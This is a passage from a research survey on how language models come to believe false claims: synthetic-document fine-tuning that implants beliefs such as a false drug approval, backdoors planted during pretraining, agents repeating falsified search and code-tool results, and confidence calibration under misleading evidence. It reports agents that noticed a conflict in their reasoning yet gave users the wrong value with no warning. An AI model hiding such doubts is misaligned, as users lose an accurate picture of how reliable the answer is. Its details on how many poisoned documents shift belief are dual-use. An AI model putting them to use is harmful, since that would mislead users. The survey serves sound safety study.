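A source's record might work better than a warning. A model could learn to rely more on a source whose statements regularly fit the rest of the training text than on one whose statements do not. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

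Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions that linked each alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. A random string of six characters at the start of each definition marked its source. In the first stage of training, the model read these definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. One source's definitions always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did. If the first source linked xyz to Cleopatra, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases from both sources, without questions, and the researchers then tested what it had learned from each source.

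The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but significant over 20 runs with new random strings. Since the strings had no meaning, the difference must have come from the first stage. It increased with the accuracy of the source's record and the size of the model, and first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

In the first stage, the unreliable source's false definitions left the model slightly worse at answering than no definitions, which suggests that it had still absorbed some of them. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one. Perhaps it had learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result, which disappeared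 when they combined the two stages.

Slocum and colleagues looked for learned trust under more natural conditions. They rewrote their synthetic documents to credit the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. None of these changes had a strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

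The two sets of results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data contained questions about thousands of people, and the source was the only clue to whether a new definition was right. An institution's name in a web page is a much weaker clue. Slocum and colleagues' documents also all agreed with one another, so there was no competing account for a credible source to outweigh. Models can apparently learn to give more weight to reliable sources, but this ability was not strong enough to keep thousands of consistent documents from swaying Llama.

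### Number, variety and share of documents

To test how many documents it takes to make a model believe a claim, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). With 10,000, the models showed high belief in the more plausible claims on the simpler tests, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

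Exact repetition could replace new documents up to a point. In another test, Slocum and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents more often. For plausible claims, they could cut the number of different documents substantially without weakening belief. But for the claim about code reviewers, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000, each of which the model would have seen about 20 times.

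Variety affected how widely the model applied a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how varied they were, starting with simple paraphrases of one description. The paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions, but variety greatly improved results on indirect ones, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. A claim that many sites merely reword may therefore be enough to change a model's answers to direct questions about it, while a claim that also appears in recipes, manuals and budgets is more likely to affect the model's reasoning elsewhere.

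The documents also had to be consistent. Revising a poor set of documents to agree with the invented description, and to support it more directly, strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. Real pages about a disputed subject rarely agree this closely. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Kang and Choi (2023) suggesting that models tend to adopt the more frequent claim when training texts conflict. If so, a false claim would have to appear more often than its corrections for a model to adopt it.

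One implanted claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had produced strong trial results and won unanimous approval in the United States. In fact, the approval was controversial and the drug was later withdrawn. A model trained only on documents making this claim sometimes brought up the drug unprompted. For example, when asked a general question about how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, it praised Relyvrio's results. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common, and starting each document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to learn to predict made it rarer still. Medical misinformation in training data could therefore reach people who never asked about the treatment, but an experiment with 40,000 documents cannot show how much of it a web corpus would need to contain for this to happen.

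### From fine-tuning to a web-scale corpus

Synthetic document fine-tuning exposes a model to a claim in a far more concentrated form than web text normally would. Half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training mix asserted the false claim, and the model was trained on them after its main training, with little later text to correct them. If the same 40,000 documents were part of a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0002% of it. Most would come long before the end of training, and pages with the true account could appear throughout.

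The use of synthetic documents is probably a lesser problem. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about true events that happened after their training data ended about as well as real documents did, and sometimes better. Real pages in the same concentration might therefore have similar effects.

The effect of false pages on a model may depend on their number or on their share of the corpus. If the number matters, a few thousand pages might be enough however large the corpus grows, whereas if the share matters, the same pages would have less and less effect. The nearest evidence comes from research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave in a set way when a particular phrase appears. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that planting a backdoor during pretraining, the main stage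 of training, takes a constant number of samples regardless of the model's size. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a constant number would be a shrinking share. But an obscure trigger phrase may appear almost nowhere else in the corpus, while a model trained on a false claim about a drug or a war also sees the pages that contradict it. False claims on subjects that few other pages discuss are closer to the backdoor case, and are probably the ones that a small number of pages could most easily teach.

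## Experiments on agents whose tools return false results

An agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and decide whether to call them again. Most of the models in the earlier experiments had to answer from the documents the experimenters supplied. An agent can check a doubtful search result by searching again, or a program's output by doing the calculation itself.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether this freedom protects agents from false results. They gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarizes documents on request) and a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes, and altered what these tools returned.

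### Searches without a dissenting result

The search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how often their answers change. Yang and colleagues chose three false answers to each question in advance. For a question asking who Germany's chancellor is, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11", the correct answer to a different question. When the correct answer was a number or a date, the invented answer was an absurd value, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

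The agent wrote its own queries, and a commercial search service returned up to five results, each with a title, a web address and some text. Before the agent read them, another model rewrote every passage that answered the question so that it gave the false answer. If no result addressed the question, this model added the false answer to the most relevant one. Yang and colleagues dropped any result that still contained the right answer. They left unrelated results alone and kept the real domains, so a false statement could appear under the address of a reputable site.

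The results therefore never gave conflicting answers, but an agent might read the same false answer in all five results, or in only one alongside four about other things. Rewording the search produced the same false answer. So the test shows how agents respond when no result contradicts the false answer, but it can't show whether five matching results sway them more than one.

In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarize three documents and could request a five-sentence summary of each. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary. For example, they changed the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, to describe the design as using convolution instead of attention. In another version, they kept the true claims and added a false one. In the code test, they multiplied or divided every number in a program's output by a factor between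 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the 300 arithmetic problems. A cruder version used factors of about 2 to 101.

### Adoption and override

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false value, counting only runs in which that value reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If a false value reaches an agent on ten questions and appears in its final answer on seven, its adoption rate is 70%. If the model can answer five of those ten questions without the tool, and the agent gave the false value on three of the five, its override rate is 60%.

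Override is a fairer measure of overreliance than adoption, because an agent that doesn't know the answer and repeats what the search returned is using the search as intended. Override also avoids a flaw in the search test. Some of the plausible false answers were once correct, so a model whose training data ended before the change might name Scholz without searching. Adoption would count that answer even though the search didn't change it.

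The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent.

| Tool | False result | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search | Invented or implausible answer | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor | Error factor up to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
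| Code executor | Error factor above 2 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

After reading plausible but false search results, the models abandoned more than half of the answers they could give correctly on their own. For instance, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had flown into space earlier without orbiting.

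Override has its own weakness, because a correct unaided answer can be a guess. A third of the documents in the sub-agent test were papers published after every model's training data ended. Models still sometimes got a paper's main claim right without the tool, presumably by inferring it from the title. The override rate was 49.4% for these papers and 18.8% for famous older ones, but abandoning a guess about a paper the model has never read is hardly a fault. The same problem affects another test, in which a sub-agent reported on a long document and the agent then answered a multiple-choice question about it. Override reached 91.9%, but the models' unaided accuracy was only 40% with four options.

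Tool errors also led to wrong answers in tasks that combined tools. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. When both tools worked, accuracy was above 98%. When both returned plausible errors, it fell to 19.8% with web search and 26.2% with the sub-agent.

### Fit and plausibility

Of the three search results, the models were most likely to accept the one with a real answer of the right kind, less likely to accept the one with an invented answer, and least likely to accept the one whose answer usually made no sense, so they did not simply repeat whatever they read. The order is the same for override, so it doesn't arise only because some of the plausible answers were outdated ones that the models already believed.

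Bayes' rule requires part of this, since a less likely claim needs stronger evidence. But no search result should persuade a model that Germany's chancellor is "11", and the models still gave unrelated answers in about one run in eight. The gap between invented and unrelated answers suggests that whether an answer fits the question matters separately from whether it is familiar. No model can have seen the invented name Teslan Fengrave in training, but it looks like an answer to a question about a person. The averages include absurd numbers and dates, though, so they don't isolate this effect.

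The code test had a similar pattern. The models adopted the altered output in 56.3% of runs when it kept the correct sign, but in 14.7% when the sign was reversed, which is easy to notice. They also adopted false results much less often for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), where it is harder to tell at a glance whether a result is about right.

Even a true result can mislead an agent when it seems to fit the question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question, which lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 points on average. The drop was larger when the text looked more like an answer.

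### Larger models and models that reason

Yang and colleagues also ran the search test, with plausible false answers, on four leading commercial models. Each model tried 90 of the questions once, unaided. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct without search | False answer reached the model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
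| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

All four models adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13.6% to 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The ranking changes if one counts all 90 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate, but it received the false answer on only 54 questions, presumably because it often answered without searching. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each received and repeated the false answer on 36% of all questions, compared with 43% for GPT-5.4 and 49% for Grok 4.6. An agent can therefore avoid a false result by not searching, but it then also misses any correction to its own knowledge.

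In the main search test, the larger of two related models always adopted fewer plausible false answers, by about 4 to 13 points. With the code executor, however, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more errors than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the reverse of a size advantage when the tool was a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to one another. Stronger models adopted its output more completely, even when they had better alternatives of their own.

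Reasoning had a larger effect on search. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning lowered the adoption of plausible false answers from 75.7% to 57.7% in the larger model and from 81.9% to 63.1% in the smaller one. Override fell further, from 66.4% to 44.1% in the larger model and from 75.2% to 38.5% in the smaller one. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the earlier comparisons between unrelated models, though the agents wrote their own queries and so did not all read the same pages. With the sub-agent, reasoning lowered adoption but slightly raised override.

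### Tool output compared with text in the prompt

To test whether models trust a result because it came from a tool, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of false content either as tool output, as information from the user, or as text under the heading "Context". The table shows how often the models adopted the false content, as an average percentage.

| Content | Tool output | From the user | Under "Context" |
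|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Document summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Results of calculations | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Search results and summaries had no more influence when they came through a tool. Text placed directly in the prompt was more persuasive than text from the search tool, which suggests that the earlier findings about documents in a prompt also apply to agents that run their own searches.

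The results for calculations were very different. The models almost always rejected a wrong number in the prompt, but accepted four in ten from the code executor. They could evidently do much of the arithmetic, so inability doesn't explain the errors. A model with a code executor may never work out the answer itself, which would leave it with nothing to compare the output with. The instructions to solve the problem with the tool may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues note that the three conditions differed in more than how they presented the content.

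### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some models did have something to compare the tool's output with. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning just before the final answer in runs where the agent adopted a plausible error. The table shows what this reasoning contained for the two Qwen3 reasoning models, which provide their full reasoning.

| Model and tool | Runs ending in the false value | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning mentioned the right value | Answer warned the user |
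|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of the code runs, the correct number appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model still gave the user the wrong one. Agents also tended to call their tools more often when the results were false, another sign that they had noticed something was wrong. But the error factor was fixed for each problem, so rerunning the same code gave the same wrong number and seemed to confirm it.

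These figures probably overstate how often the models doubted the false value itself. Another language model labelled the reasoning, and it counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts. It also counted mentions of the right value, even if the reasoning later rejected that value. In a check on search runs, it found nearly all the conflicts that human readers had identified, but the readers saw no conflict in about 16% of the runs it marked. The GPT and Gemini models release only summaries of their reasoning, and many runs had no readable summary. Conflicts appeared much less often in the two GPT models' summaries, possibly because those models had fewer doubts or because the summaries left them out.

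Across 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of its answers that repeated a false search result. Excluding that model, the share was 1.5%. The instructions asked models to end their response with a short answer, which may have discouraged warnings, but allowed other text before it.

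Without these warnings, an answer looks more certain than the reasoning behind it. Suppose an agent gives the false value in two conversations, but while reasoning, it notices a conflict in only one of them. If both final answers are just "Albert II", the user can't tell which one followed an unresolved doubt. Calibration tests measure a separate effect, whether a search raises the confidence that a model states as a number.

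A model that expresses doubt is not always weighing the evidence. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words early in the runs that later failed, but still followed the misleading evidence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, instructions to verify conflicting results and labels marking results as unreliable somewhat reduced the adoption of false results, but most of it remained.

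### When deferring to a search is reasonable

Arguably, these agents did what a sensible person would do. Facts change after a model's training ends, the prompt gave the current date, and every relevant search result gave the same answer. Deferring to search results also improved accuracy when the results were unaltered. The six models in the presentation test answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without searching, and 94.2% with unaltered results.

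FreshQA's labels can be used to test this defense because they identify facts that don't change, such as which animal orbited Earth first, and the defense doesn't apply to those. The table gives the results for plausible false answers, pooled over the 14 models.

| How often the answer changes | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

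Adoption is higher for facts that change more often, as expected if models know less about recent events. Override hardly differs between facts that change often and facts that don't. If the models had abandoned correct answers mainly because those answers might be out of date, override would have been much lower for facts that never change.

Individual models showed opposite patterns that the average obscures. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's results roughly fit the objection, with an override rate of 20.8% for facts that never change and 48.1% for those that change fast. GPT-OSS-20B showed the reverse, with rates of 80.6% and 50.0%, respectively. Some models may therefore consider whether a fact could have changed, but models do not generally do so.

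A weaker form of the objection survives, because an override is not always an error of reasoning. Agreement can justify giving up even a timeless fact. Suppose a model is 90% sure of Laika and gives Albert II the other 10%. If each result is as informative as a review in the supplement example, five independent results should change the model's answer, but five copies of one report should not. If the model is 99.9% sure of Laika, even five independent results should leave it close to evenly divided. Yang and colleagues did not measure how sure the models were, and the agents had no way to know that one program had edited all the results.

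The agents also could not reach the right answer through the search tool, which matters because agents often recover when they receive better evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered tool results about data tables but left the tables intact. In one controlled test, false results made the first answer wrong on all 24 tasks. When the second attempt received correct results, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 reviews that began with the false result still in view. When the second result was also false, none succeeded.

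Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that older models also depended on later evidence. They asked questions that require several facts and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence, 39.1 when only the first result was misleading, and 4.7 when every result was. GPT-4o withstood a single misleading result much better, but its score fell from 52.7 without evidence to 2.8 when every result was misleading.

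An agent may be right to prefer the search results to its memory, but it should still tell the user when its reasoning has found a conflict between them. Agents also fail when the results are not unanimous. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed one false article at the top of the search results in an artificial web of thousands of truthful ones. The agents could search as often as they liked, but their accuracy collapsed. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions remained answerable. These agents had to look past a convincing first result to find the correct evidence, which Tao and Yin's agents were given directly.

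## Calibration tests with false or conflicting evidence

Agents rarely warn users in words about a doubtful tool result, but a model can also express doubt by stating lower confidence. If stated confidence fell whenever the evidence was false or contradictory, users would still know which answers to check.

By Bayes' rule, when two equally reliable sources contradict each other, the second should undo the confidence that the first created. In the supplement example, an assertion multiplies the odds by 4 and a denial divides them by 4, so one of each leaves the reader at the original 10%. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the matching requirement for models "evidence-state calibration". A model's confidence should equal its chance of being right on the evidence it has, and should change whenever the evidence changes that chance. They note that most calibration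 research treats the input as fixed, so it doesn't test whether confidence changes with the evidence.

### Contradictions added to a correct passage

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions with different passages. They drew 800 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and 150 from the smaller Bamboogle. The models reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

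Every question came with a passage that supported the correct answer, either alone or with two passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Gemini's counterfactual passages supported a wrong answer, its relevant passages covered the same subject without answering the question, and its irrelevant passages were about something else. The table gives averages over the four question sets for two models. The ranges cover the results with the correct passage placed first, second or third.

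| Passages in the context | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two counterfactual passages | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |
| With two relevant passages | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
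| With two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |

Contradictions raised ECE by far the most. In Liu and colleagues' plots for Natural Questions and Bamboogle, average confidence was similar whether or not the context contained a contradiction. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the higher ECE means that accuracy dropped by roughly 30 percentage points or more. Liu and colleagues describe the ECE increase on these two sets as 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, but those figures fit their tables only as percentage points. In relative terms, ECE about quadrupled.

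In one of their examples, this happened even though the model identified the conflict. The question asked for the home planet of Maggie's father in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The correct passage named Rigel VII, and the two false ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama identified the disagreement, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage made the "most direct statement", and gave its answer a confidence of 80%. A reader with no other evidence should have given each planet about one chance in three.

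The results were worst on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no. Llama's ECE there rose from 0.046 to between 0.492 and 0.648, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.290, meaning its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones. Two false passages about a yes-or-no question must support the same wrong answer, whereas those in the Simpsons example supported different ones. The result therefore fits the experiments on repetition, although yes-or-no questions differ from the others in other ways too.

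Added text that didn't contradict the correct passage did less harm. It tended to raise average confidence, even though it contained no further evidence for the answer. Llama's ECE rose by about 0.05 to 0.07, but the DeepSeek model's rose by no more than 0.03, so the paper's claim that even irrelevant text causes obvious harm fits Llama better.

Llama also received sets of passages that lacked the correct one. With only counterfactual passages, its ECE reached 0.777, which in practice means it was very confident and almost always wrong. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.273 and its AUROC was 0.738, higher than with the correct passage alone. Its confidence therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the passages were irrelevant, but failed when they offered a false answer.

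Before these controlled tests, Liu and colleagues gave four models the top three passages from ordinary Wikipedia searches. Average ECE ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method. They attribute these errors mainly to noise in the retrieved passages, but their results only partly support that. Llama's ECE was at least 0.409 with real search results but only about 0.26 or 0.27 when none of the passages was useful. Counterfactual passages raised it, but Wikipedia seldom contradicts itself on simple facts, so some other difference between the two tests probably contributed.

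Good evidence can improve both a model's accuracy and its calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with and without a passage to read. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", as its confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with the passage in all five models. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, it fell from 0.411 to 0.244, while accuracy rose from 53% to 70%.

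### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

Most users see only the wording of an answer, not a stated percentage, so Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, judged confidence from the wording. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations.

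Each question came with three passages, of which none, some or all were misleading. The clean passages were Wikipedia excerpts that Yigit-Sert found by searching for the question together with its correct answer. Llama 3.1 wrote the misleading ones, with instructions to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The models were prompted to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed.

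Yigit-Sert's parametric override rate takes the questions a model answers correctly without passages and measures the share it gets wrong with passages. Any wrong or missing answer counts, whereas Yang and colleagues' tests count only answers that repeat the planted value.

To measure confidence, Yigit-Sert labelled each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2), then calculated:

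confidence inflation = average confidence of wrong answers with misleading passages − average confidence of wrong answers with clean passages

Both averages include only the questions that the model had answered correctly without passages.

| Passages | Override, GPT-4o | Override, Llama 3.1 | Confidence inflation, GPT-4o | Confidence inflation, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% | – | – |
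| Two clean, one misleading | 41.9% | 47.9% | 1.165 | 0.873 |
| One clean, two misleading | 45.9% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Three misleading | 56.8% | 56.3% | 1.607 | 1.591 |

One misleading passage added little to the override rates, which were already high with clean passages. GPT-4o had answered 74 questions correctly on its own. It lost 28 of those answers after reading clean passages and 31 when one of the three passages was misleading. Llama also lost three more answers with the misleading passage than with clean ones. (Its percentages fit a total of 48 questions, not the 49 that the paper gives.) A statistical test across all four conditions found a significant effect in both models, but it does not show that a single misleading passage has a significant effect.

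The confidence scores may explain why clean passages did so much harm. The scale ends at 2, so an inflation of 1.607 means that GPT-4o's wrong answers after clean passages averaged less than 0.4, and at least three in five of them must have been hedged. Yigit-Sert did not check by hand that the Wikipedia excerpts contained the answer, and a reply that the passages did not settle the question would have counted as both wrong and hedged. Many of these "overrides" may therefore have been reasonable responses to incomplete evidence.

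Confidence inflation may therefore compare hedged replies to missing evidence with firm replies to false evidence. The two averages also come from different questions, since the model did not fail on the same ones each time. The measure can't show that a model became surer of the same wrong answer, but it does indicate that a false passage can lead a model to give a firm wrong answer instead of a hedged one. In one case, a model with no passages correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion. After reading two misleading passages and a clean one, it answered 97 billion and gave no hint that the passages disagreed.

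When a third of the evidence was misleading, confidence in wrong answers rose by 1.165 points in GPT-4o and 0.873 in Llama. These figures are uncertain because they are based on about 30 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 23 from Llama, and on one person's judgement of tone. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, in one sentence if possible, which left little room for hedging.

### Search tools and code tools

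Neither of these tests let the model look for evidence itself. Xuan and colleagues compared a model without tools, the same model instructed to use a tool, and a version trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The tool was a Wikipedia search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table gives each version's accuracy, followed by its mean confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

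| Tool and question set | No tool | Instructed to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5%; 0.879 | 34.3%; 0.901 | 43.1%; 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7%; 0.859 | 22.4%; 0.911 | 27.4%; 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2%; 0.968 | 4.4%; 0.915 | 18.2%; 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7%; 0.968 | 5.8%; 0.904 | 19.8%; 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4%; 0.971 | 48.6%; 0.913 | 77.0%; 0.890 |

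Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback. Search results are noisy and open to interpretation, whereas a program returns a definite result that the model can reason from. A related explanation is that a faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search engine returns its best matches without indicating whether they are wrong.

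The experiment's headline figures do not separate the effect of search from any effect of training. On Natural Questions, instructions to search raised confidence by only 0.022, and the remaining 0.047 came with the reinforcement learning. The significant difference that Xuan and colleagues report is between the model without tools and the trained version. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the training, and testing this would require a version trained in the same way without search.

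The benefit of code tools is also uncertain. When the model only had instructions to use the interpreter, its accuracy fell on all three sets of mathematics problems, by nearly 15 points on MATH-500. Its lower confidence may simply reflect trouble writing programs that worked. The trained version is better evidence of a benefit, because it was more accurate and less confident when wrong, but its average confidence in wrong answers on MATH-500 was still 0.890.

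All these figures come from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that models of about this size often state near-maximum confidence anyway, so small changes near the top of the scale may show little about how larger models respond to evidence. Xuan and colleagues did not plant false results, so their test shows the effect of ordinary search results on questions that the model failed to answer.

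Coding agents are not reliably well calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished coding work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The expected calibration error was 0.42 for a GPT model and 0.37 for a Claude model, and both models' estimates were barely better than chance at separating correct work from incorrect work (AUROC about 0.55). The reviewers tended to look for signs that the code was right and rarely tried to make it fail. One agent gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct because the change was small and plausible.

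### Larger search systems

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test whether agents can find hard-to-locate facts on the web. Agents also state their confidence in each answer. Xuan and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents with search have higher calibration errors than models without tools. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese version with 289 questions. They started each question from a short answer, wrote several conditions that the answer had to meet, and kept the question only if major search engines did not show the answer on their first page of results.

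Their main example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it, while its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout in both cases, its average confidence was about 82% without search and 73% with it. Confidence would then have fallen with search, though by less than accuracy did. The model would still be poorly calibrated, but a drop in confidence differs from Xuan and colleagues' finding that search made a model surer of its wrong answers.

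The other results suggest that search does not generally make calibration worse. The nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the 15 models without search. DeepSeek's standard search mode had an error of 66%, while DeepSeek-V3 without search had 72%. OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest accuracy of any system, 42.9%, and a calibration error of only 9%, an exception that Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. These comparisons involve different products, so they don't isolate the effect of search.

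Newer systems remain poorly calibrated on questions of this kind. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 544 questions from links between Wikipedia articles and gave 11 models a search tool and a browser. Calibration errors ranged from 31% to 76%. The last column of the table adds accuracy to calibration error to give the highest average confidence consistent with both.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
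|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72% | 85% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 9.7% | 76% | 86% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy, but Claude's average confidence was far lower, so a model can search without being severely overconfident. Zhao and colleagues did not run the models without search, so we can't tell from their results whether searching made calibration better or worse.

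These tests also exaggerate overconfidence because of how their makers chose the questions. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an earlier search agent answered correctly several times, and Zhou and colleagues revised questions that two chatbots with search could answer easily. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly and reports 80% confidence. If a test keeps mostly questions that similar models get wrong, the same model will look badly overconfident, although it had no information about how the questions were chosen. Missing confidence figures may add to the problem, because BrowseComp's grading prompt records 100% when an answer gives no figure, and Zhao and colleagues say that some models left it out.

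Even badly calibrated confidence can help a user choose between answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) grouped answers to BrowseComp questions by stated confidence. The best model was right only 53.33% of the time on answers given 90% to 94% confidence. But its accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when confidence was above 95%. A user therefore had good reason to prefer an answer with 95% confidence to one with 60%, even though 95% was far too high as a probability of being right.

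Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested agents that forecast events and found that web search consistently helped on economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm on politics, science and technology. It also cites Lacombe and colleagues (2025), who found that search improved calibration on general questions. The effect of search on confidence evidently depends on the subject and on how good the search results are. The controlled tests with planted contradictions are better evidence of what false material does, but they used much smaller or older models.

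### Agreement between samples of one model

Stated confidence is often unreliable, so many systems use self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, as a substitute. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Mel Stuart" and "It was Stuart" count as one. It then measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the formula is

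semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

where each p is the share of samples in one group. If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Suppose a model is asked ten times, without documents, who produced *Willy Wonka*. Five samples name Margulies and Wolper, three name Mel Stuart and two name Roald Dahl. The most common answer is right, but it has only 50% agreement, and the entropy is 1.03. Now suppose the search returns the fan page saying Stuart produced the film himself, and all ten samples repeat it. Agreement rises to 100% and entropy falls to 0, but the answer is now wrong.

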